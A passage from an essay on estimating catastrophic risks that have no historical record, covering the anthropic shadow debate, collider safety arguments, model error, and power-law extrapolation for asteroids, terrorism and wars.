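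The hardest case for Thomas is an eruption that always kills everyone. Jack then knows without looking that none has ever happened. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Thomas replies that Jack still has evidence, because life has lasted until his generation, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common. Jack is like someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. His observed frequency of zero is probably too low, but the same is true of any record with no events.

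Thomas also repeats Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation for vacuum decay, using the fact that our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years. At 95% confidence, this gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion. Their bound was weaker than necessary because they treated survival as unusable evidence.

Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 estimate of human extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Our species' survival for about 200,000 years favors a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of a million. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues worried that a species might need most of that time before it could study its own past, in which case any species that looked back would find a long safe period. Thomas answers that the safe period is still evidence of a low risk, even if nobody could have looked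 back without one.

### What the argument assumes about who we are

People often compare the anthropic shadow to survivorship bias. Thomas describes a researcher, David, who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, their survival would have been good evidence.

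To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so she can count the Earth's survival as evidence. Jack can know everything she knows about the Earth, and they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no way for that difference to bear on volcanoes, so he concludes that Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

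This step needs an assumption about self-location, or what to believe about who and where one is. The assumption, which seems hard to deny, is that before Jack takes into account which of the two he is, he must consider himself equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate.

Thomas also needs a more controversial assumption. Normally, if we know that an event has a 50% chance, we should be 50% confident that it will happen. This rule becomes ambiguous when the event affects how many people exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100. One of them knows only that he is in this world. He then learns that he is Jacob, who exists either way. The probability of being Jacob is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so learning his name multiplies his odds on the small world by 10. He can be 50% confident in each outcome before he learns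 his name or afterwards, but not both.

Thomas applies the rule after people know who they are. He thinks our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on what we would believe in the bizarre state of not knowing who, where or when we are. Applying the rule before people know who they are can lead to the doomsday argument, according to which humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think.

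In a discussion of the paper that Rose (2024) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was just relying on the self-indication assumption, which gives extra probability to worlds with more observers. A commenter named Trammell answered with an example in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and the world lasts at most two years. Someone alive in the second year should put the probability of the higher risk at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Both the self-indication assumption and its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, give this answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their world.

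Lukas Finnveden then showed that the two assumptions can give different answers if there is a second inhabited planet. In his version, self-sampling gives 38.5% and self-indication still gives 36%. Trammell replied that this gap comes from the doomsday argument, and that both figures are well below the initial 50%. To stay at 50%, as a full anthropic shadow requires, people would have to compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Finnveden called that "a pretty wild reference class to just assume", and neither knew of anyone who had argued for it.

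Alexander raised a better objection. Most planets cannot support life, and the fact that we live on one that can doesn't show that such planets are common. Survivors seem bound to overestimate how common the conditions for their survival are, so Alexander asked why they wouldn't also underestimate the things that could kill them. Trammell answered that our survival is evidence about our own planet and not about the others. This seems right, and part of Ćirković's original claim still holds. If some planets are much more dangerous than others, observers will mostly live on the safer ones, and the Earth's history will be a poor guide to the dangers on a typical planet, though it can still be a good guide to those on Earth.

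Another commenter, Will Howard, argued that survivors who trust their record make bad decisions, but withdrew the objection after simulating the game he had based it on. In the game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, replacing it each time, and dies if it is red. After many rounds, the survivors choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard had argued that they would do better to keep their original estimate of how common red balls are, because survivors will always conclude that red is rare, even when it isn't. He found in the simulation that learning from survival gave the better strategy.

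For example, suppose 500 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 500 have jars with 5%. After ten rounds, about 54 of the first group and 299 of the second are alive. If all 353 draw again, about 26 die, but if they all take the fixed risk of about 10%, about 35 die. Players who ignored their survival would still estimate the risk of drawing at 12.5%, the original average, so they would choose the fixed risk and more of them would die.

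### Nuclear close calls

Many catastrophes would leave plenty of witnesses, which makes it easier to judge how much the anthropic shadow matters in practice. Dan Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on near misses gives nuclear examples. The Pentagon recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for serious accidents with nuclear weapons, including losses and unintended launches. The journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the real number is probably in the hundreds. In 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer was so realistic that Soviet leaders put their forces on high alert.

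If Schlosser is right that hundreds of accidents, rather than the official 32, passed without a nuclear explosion, then the average accident was less dangerous than the official count suggests. This is not very reassuring, because there were also more accidents that could have caused an explosion.

Suppose someone thinks each of ten crises had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance that all ten would end peacefully is only 5.6%. Either the world was lucky, or 25% was too high. The anthropic shadow appears to offer another explanation, which is that nobody would be discussing the crises if one had ended in war, so we were bound to find a peaceful record.

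But most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. Suppose a world averages three nuclear wars in 81 years, each with a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Only 5% of such worlds would have no nuclear war in that time. If we count only the worlds in which people survive, the figure rises to just 7%. So 81 years without a nuclear war are strong evidence that our world isn't that dangerous, whether or not we accept the anthropic shadow.

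A defender could reply that a nuclear war would leave far fewer people with the time or universities to study risk. If it left a tenth as many, Q would in effect be 0.1 again, and Ćirković's large error would return. Only an argument like Thomas's overcomes this objection, because it applies no matter how few survivors can study risk.

Near misses are also evidence about natural extinction risks. A commenter on the Cold Button Issues blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that scientists know of few if any events that came close to killing everyone. If deadly asteroids and eruptions were common and we had survived by luck, the geological record should contain many slightly smaller ones.

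### Failed predictions of doom

The post is a reply to Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The blogger objects that only survivors can see such a prediction fail, so the past failures don't show that doomsday preachers are unreliable.

Suppose ten preachers each named a date for the end of the world, and they were good enough that the world had a 20% chance of ending on each date. The chance of surviving all ten dates would be 11%, compared with close to 100% if the preachers knew nothing. By Thomas's reasoning, our survival favours the view that they knew nothing by about 9 to 1. The blogger's argument would make that ratio 1, so no number of failed predictions could count against a preacher of total destruction.

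Toby Crisford challenged this in the comments with an example much like Thomas's barking dog. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and after each head there is some chance that he paints a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias from the heads they saw and ignore the tile. Crisford asked why being alive should differ from having a blue tile. The blogger answered that a person can see a red tile but cannot observe being dead. Crisford accepted the difference but could not see why it should change the estimate.

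Failed prophecies may still tell us little about a new warning, because the new warning may rest on different evidence. A preacher's prediction from scripture and an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's path belong in different reference classes. The blogger mentions a reply of this kind but prefers the anthropic shadow, which is a weaker reply. Briggs later explained that his main point was that warnings about artificial intelligence closely resemble messianic prophecies. If people believe both for the same reasons, the failure of the prophecies counts against the warnings, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they do.

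### A world ruler would leave witnesses

Ćirković and Thomas write about extinction, so applying their arguments to total control is an inference. In Ćirković's model, the size of the error depends on how likely anyone is to survive and look back. A ruler normally needs subjects, so if someone had gained permanent total control of the world in the past, people would probably be living under that rule today, and they would know about it.

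When humanity is certain to survive an event (Q = 1), Ćirković's formula gives the event's true probability, P, so there is no error. If one in ten world rulers would have killed everyone, a true chance of 50% that one had arisen would appear to be 47%. Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can therefore treat the absence of a world ruler as ordinary evidence of how hard it has been to become one.

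Total control by a machine with no use for people could be different, since it might leave no witnesses.

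## Can theory stand in for missing observations?

When there is no record of a situation, people can still reason from a theory they have tested elsewhere. Physicists did this before several experiments that might have gone disastrously wrong. They wrote down their reasoning, so we can check how they reasoned and how well.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion to start, the energy might heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

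Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly as radiation from hot electrons. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch and release a great deal of energy each time. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains reached its minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

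The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started." Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, went further in a 1991 interview and called ignition "incredibly impossible", according to a transcript quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. But the report ends by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

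The air did not catch fire in 1945 or in any later test. Whether a bomb ignites the air depends on fixed physical laws and hardly on luck, so one test settled the question for bombs of that size. But that result is only weak evidence that the physicists had been right to be so confident, because someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 would also have expected the air not to burn.

### Black holes and strangelets

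The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started in 2000, some people feared that it might make a black hole, trigger vacuum decay or produce a strangelet. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it turned the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

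In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used a short calculation to assess whether a collision could form a black hole. They imagined all the energy of a collision packed into the smallest region it could occupy, and found that gravity there would have only 10⁻²², or one part in ten thousand billion billion, of the strength needed.

A strangelet disaster would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to be able to make them, and their charge would have to be negative. Each condition was unlikely according to theory, but physicists could not use theory to calculate exact probabilities.

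### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some carry far more energy than any particle in a collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used this evidence to assess the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva.

1. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts that hits a proton at rest causes a collision as energetic as those in the LHC.
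2. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. This figure comes from multiplying the measured rate by the Earth's surface area and its age.
3. The LHC's two main detectors each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lifetimes. The Earth has therefore already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.
4. The Sun has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.
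5. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars are still there, so such collisions do not destroy them.

The LHC's collisions therefore only seemed to be unprecedented. Similar collisions had been happening for billions of years, even though nobody had recorded them.

From the Earth's 100,000 programmes alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the chance of disaster per programme, which is uncomfortably high when the whole planet is at stake. Including the stars raises the number of programmes to 10³¹ and lowers the limit to 3 × 10⁻³¹. It also avoids the concern about survivorship bias that led Tegmark and Bostrom to calculate their own bound, since we could watch a distant star explode.

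### When natural collisions match artificial ones

The argument works only if natural collisions resemble artificial ones in every way that affects the danger, and they differ in one important way. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so anything heavy they make may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products keep moving forward at nearly the speed of light.

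Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, explain that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would probably break apart when it next hit a nucleus, while one made at RHIC might be slow enough to survive and come to rest. The Moon's survival might then be no evidence about RHIC's safety. This is a proper way to challenge a precedent, because it rests on a specific difference and a physical reason to think that difference matters.

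They looked for natural collisions without this flaw. Sometimes two cosmic rays with similar energies meet head-on in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift in the gas between stars, and some would end up inside new stars and destroy them, which would look like a supernova. But astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet in one RHIC collision must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, this gives an annual risk below 2 in a billion.

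They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." This wording is odd because, if the true risk were as high as the bound allows, running RHIC for that long would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet.

The supernova argument has a gap too. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star. They didn't think this likely, and they added that anyone willing to make arbitrary assumptions about physics can get around any bound.

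The colliding nuclei also differ. RHIC used gold, which is rare among cosmic rays, and nobody had measured how many nuclei that heavy arrive at the relevant energies. The physicists had to extrapolate from iron and from heavier nuclei at lower energies. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* shows how much such choices matter. The Moon's survival implies that RHIC's risk over ten years was below 2 in 10 billion, 2 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on which of three sets of assumptions about how strangelets form is used.

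CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026) reports that RHIC's last beams circulated on 6 February 2026. The collider had produced over 300 trillion collisions, according to the public radio station WSHU (2026). Even if we count all of them as similar trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ per collision. Dar and colleagues had calculated a limit 100,000 times lower before RHIC started. If their reasoning was sound, it provided more reassurance than 25 years of running the machine.

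### Black holes at the LHC

The calculation that ruled out black holes at RHIC assumed that gravity works as usual at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records that advances in string theory later undermined the case that colliders could not make black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at short range, so the LHC might produce tiny black holes.

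In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments, each designed to work if the one before it failed.

Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider began with Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes lose energy by radiation. A black hole as small as one the collider might produce should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists widely accept the theory, but nobody has observed such radiation directly.

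If Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them despite their speed, yet both have survived for billions of years. This argument would fail only if black holes could lose their charge without evaporating, but the two processes depend on similar quantum principles.

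Giddings and Mangano then supposed that even this could happen. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside it and grow. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity returned to its ordinary strength. Below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, if black holes from the LHC could threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed these stars.

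At each uncertain step, they chose the assumption least favourable to safety, so they assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has done no harm. The safety argument does not automatically apply to higher-energy colliders, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

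### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested their first solid-fuel hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their best guess for its yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

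The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly failed to see that the heavier one, lithium-7, would also produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise cites the unexpected contribution of the lithium fuel.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that the lithium-7 story is false. Using modern calculations at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, obtained similar results with different computer programs. The story had been easy to believe because physicists did badly underestimate how often the reaction occurs. Their estimate rose more than sixfold between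 March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme conditions, but think the real reason may never be known.

The designers had a good theory, some earlier tests and strong reasons to be careful. The result still fell far outside the range they gave, presumably because the range covered only the errors they had thought of. An error of 2.5 times in the wrong direction would have made no practical difference to a margin of 10²², but it would have wiped out the narrowest margin in the atmospheric ignition report. No bomb of the time could have heated enough air for that to matter.

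### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report usually gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for the possibility that it isn't, which is known as model error. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

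Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very good, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. We also think disaster would be unlikely even if it were flawed, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The formula gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. In a billion such cases, the argument would be sound in 999 million, and about one of those would end in disaster. The argument would be flawed in the other million, and 1,000 of those would end in disaster. Almost all the risk comes from the flawed arguments, so lowering the report's figure further would barely change the total.

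The chance that an argument is flawed matters much less for ordinary risks. If an argument puts a risk at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can hardly change the total. Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, by contrast, has almost no effect on the total. Even with only a one in a trillion chance of a flaw, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster given a flaw, the total would be 10⁻²⁴.

Kent had raised the same concern about RHIC. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

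### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues began with retractions to estimate how often published arguments are flawed. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. One statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

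A theoretical argument can also fail because of a mistake in calculation. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which is over a million times larger than the risk Dar and colleagues calculated.

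These rates probably overstate how often a conclusion is wrong, because most mistakes don't reverse a conclusion. The RHIC review seems to contain an example. Its figure of 10⁻²² comes from the formula 2GM/Rc², which equals 1 for a black hole. The mass and radius stated in the review give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the printed number is too large by a factor of tens of billions. With either number, gravity is far too weak to form a black hole.

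Ord and colleagues divide possible failures into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave out something important, even though the theory behind it is right. Or the theory itself can be inadequate. Their example is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

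Castle Bravo is their main example of a bad model, and they give the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected. The prediction still failed, but we no longer know what kind of failure it was. They also say that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety case, until Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that our survival might have been luck. If Thomas is right that survival is evidence of safety, the flaw was much smaller than they thought. Neither point affects their formula, but both make it harder to say how often physicists' safety arguments fail.

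### If the argument fails, how likely is disaster?

Nobody knows the value of P(X | not A), and it could be tiny. A flaw in the case for the LHC's safety would not mean that the LHC was dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about RHIC when they wrote that the assumptions that invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets more likely.

Ord and colleagues agree that P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is very hard to estimate, but they think anyone who relies on a very low value has to argue for it. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They consider this too bold to assume without a substantial argument.

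That seems too demanding as a general rule. If the argument for safety fails, we should return to roughly the probability of disaster we would have assigned without it, which for most experiments is far below 0.15%. If that probability is one in a million, the same calculation gives less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody need worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world. The LHC is a harder case because physicists had described a way it could do so, however unlikely.

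They also answer the objection that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. When the reported risk is one in a billion, it has almost no room to be lower and a great deal of room to be higher. They even apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and we should accept the reported figure, the risk in the earlier example is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

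A second argument helps most when it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each of Giddings and Mangano's three arguments has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But the arguments about evaporation and charge both depend on quantum theory. If one mistake would defeat both, the chance that all three fail rises to one in a million. The argument from white dwarfs adds more protection because it relies on different evidence.

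Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, as the Livermore physicist did for Castle Bravo, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. If a theory predicts smaller, more common accidents as well as catastrophes, they suggest checking it against the smaller accidents.

### Theories of human conduct

Most of these methods work poorly for predicting how a ruler with total control would behave. Jaffe and colleagues were willing to trust imperfect calculations about quarks when the safety margin was many orders of magnitude. No theory of human conduct has a margin that large. A psychologist who believes that fear makes rulers cruel might predict that 30% of perfectly secure rulers would be cruel, rather than 60%. Those figures differ by a factor of two, which is smaller than the error made by the designers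 of Castle Bravo.

The chance that the theory is wrong is also much larger. Suppose a theory says that only 10% of secure rulers would be cruel, but there is a 30% chance that it is mistaken, in which case the figure is 60%. The formula gives

(0.1 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.25

Most of that 25% comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. Even if the theory implied that secure rulers were never cruel, the estimate would still be 18%.

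We also cannot make the argument safer by assuming the worst at every step. Konopinski and his colleagues could do that and still find that the air would not burn. If we assume the worst about a ruler's character, advisers and motives, we will conclude that the ruler is cruel. There is no natural equivalent of cosmic rays either, since nobody has held total control unnoticed in some other part of the world. A theory based on people who still had others to fear may be right about someone with total control, but nobody has tested it on such a person.

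## When does evidence from ordinary cases carry over to an extreme one?

Nobody has recorded an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth, but astronomers know roughly how often it happens. They get the figure partly by extrapolation, which means applying findings from observed cases to a case outside the observed range. Extrapolation is reliable when the same causes are at work in the extreme case, no new cause enters, and there is good reason to think that the relationship found in the data keeps the same form beyond it.

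### Asteroids

Small asteroids hit the Earth often enough to count, because satellites detect the flash when one explodes in the atmosphere. According to *NEOMOD 2* (2023), which presents a model of the asteroids that pass near the Earth, satellite records imply that an object about 10 metres wide or larger arrives roughly once every 10 years. Larger objects are rarer, and the rate falls as a power of the diameter D:

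rate(D) = rate(10 m) × (D / 10 m)^(−b)

*Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) gives b as 2.7 for explosions in the Earth's atmosphere. A one-kilometre asteroid is 100 times as wide as a ten-metre one, so the formula predicts that its impacts are 100^2.7, or about 250,000, times as rare. That is one every 2.5 million years.

Astronomers can check this without waiting for an impact. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), an updated version of the model, uses telescope surveys to estimate that about 830 asteroids near the Earth are more than a kilometre wide. On average, each has about a 1 in 530 million chance of hitting us in any year, so one of them should hit about every 640,000 years. The same comparison is possible at other sizes:

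| Minimum width | Interval extrapolated from explosions | Interval from the asteroid model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 years (observed) | 40 years |
| 140 m | 12,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 1 km | 2.5 million years | 640,000 years |
| 5 km | 190 million years | 33 million years |

At one kilometre the extrapolation is wrong by a factor of four, which is a good result given that the rate falls 250,000-fold.

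Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works because the causes barely change with size. The planets' gravity affects the orbits of boulder-sized and mountain-sized asteroids in the same way, and nothing protects the Earth from the larger ones. Astronomers have also counted asteroids of intermediate sizes, so they don't have to assume that the relation keeps the same shape. It is slightly wavy, which is why the difference between the two columns of the table grows.

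A new cause affects the number of asteroids smaller than about 100 metres. Tidal forces can tear apart an asteroid that passes close to a planet, and the fragments add to the number of small objects. According to *NEOMOD 3*, this raises b from about 2.6 to 3.1 in that range. Someone who measured 3.1 there and used it for sizes up to a kilometre would predict an impact of that size every 16 million years, about 25 times too rarely.

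Astronomers still disagree about how often ten-metre objects hit the Earth, even though they have seen them explode. Cheng and Scolnic converted four records of impacts to a common size and got average intervals of 2 to 14 years between impacts. These rates are 2 to 21 times higher than those in their own simulations. Comets may account for part of the gap. *NEOMOD 3* has a similar gap, possibly because of another extrapolation. Astronomers need to know how reflective an asteroid is to work out its size from its brightness, and the model assumes that small asteroids follow the pattern of reflectivity found in those over 100 metres wide.

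The choice of b can greatly change estimates of how often large objects hit the Moon. Cheng and Scolnic extrapolated from flashes made by objects a few centimetres wide to impacts by ten-metre ones. With a published b of 2.18, a ten-metre object hits the Moon every 8 years, but with another published value, 2.70, it does so only every 140 years.

An impact rate is also only part of the risk to humanity. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will come, but can't reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

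### Terrorist attacks

Deaths from terrorism also follow a regular pattern, but there is no equivalent of counting the asteroids. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely it was that those years would include an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. They removed that attack from the data, so the deadliest one left was a truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people, and fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten.

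One of the curves was a power law, the same kind of relation as the one for asteroids. The chance that an attack kills at least x people falls as

x^(−(α − 1))

with α at about 2.4, so an attack with ten times as many deaths is about 25 times rarer. On this curve, there was a 30% chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York. Two other standard curves, which fall faster at the far end, gave 19% and 11%. All three fitted the recorded attacks, and statistical tests could not choose between them.

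This was good enough to answer Clauset and Woodard's question, which was whether the attack was a freak event that the earlier pattern could not explain. Even a probability of 11% is too high for such an event.

Waiting for more data would help only slowly in choosing between the curves. Assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the forecast chance of another attack that size between 2012 and 2021 was 46% with the power law and 19% with the lowest curve. A decade without one would then have a probability of 54% under the power law and 81% under the lowest curve, so it would favour the lowest curve by only 1.5 to 1.

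The disagreement grows with distance from the data. As an exercise, titotal extended the power law to a single attack that kills everyone on Earth, and got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate at least 1,000 times smaller.

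He also notes that the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. By the formula above, increasing the death toll by a factor of 10 million makes an attack about 3,000 times rarer if α is 1.5, and 100 trillion times rarer if it is 3. King and Zeng (2006) prove more generally in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that conclusions depend more on the choice of model the further they lie from the data. They warn that even when a model fits the data well, its conclusions about a distant case can rest mostly on convenient assumptions that few people would defend.

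The usual margins of error can understate the uncertainty in extending evidence from ordinary cases to an extreme one. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data with known true probabilities. They calculated ranges that should have contained the true probability of a catastrophe 90% of the time. In four of their six set-ups the ranges did so about 90% of the time, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

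### Wars

The largest wars dominate the record even more than the largest terrorist attacks do. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this kind of distribution by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring these people in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants did not exist.

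The data cover the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes of these wars fit a power law in which a war with ten times as many deaths is only about 3.4 times rarer. If the process that produces wars doesn't change, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years is 43%.

Many scholars think the process did change after 1945. Wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 6 years on average before 1940, but only every 13 years from then until 2003. Clauset simulated a world in which the underlying risk never changes and found a lull at least that quiet 62% of the time. The lull would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing evidence of a more peaceful world.

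A pattern found in one kind of war may not hold for another. There have been about three times as many civil wars as interstate wars, but Clauset leaves them out of the data because they have different causes and fewer of them are very large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds the same difference in size, even though civil wars can last far longer.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a longer record of 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. It scales the deaths to today's population to compare conflicts from different centuries. The best-fitting power law has an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Under the fitted values, about 1 in 560 of the conflicts with over 145,000 deaths would exceed that limit.

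They solved this by stretching the scale of deaths before fitting the curve. With Y for the number of deaths, H for the world's population and L for the smallest conflict counted, the stretched number is

L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

This stretching hardly changes the figures for most wars. A war that killed 1% of humanity stays at about 1%, and one that killed 19%, the largest share in Cirillo and Taleb's record, becomes about 21%. But a war that killed 90% would become 230%, and one that killed everyone would become infinite. They fitted an ordinary power law to the stretched numbers and converted the result back, so the final curve can't include death tolls larger than the population.

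With this limit, the average death toll for conflicts above 145,000 deaths is about 37 million, roughly twice the average for those that actually happened. The difference comes from wars larger than any on record. Over the range of recorded wars, the curves with and without the limit are almost identical. Cirillo and Taleb knew about the limit from the size of the population and could not have found it from the death tolls alone.

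### When the weapons change

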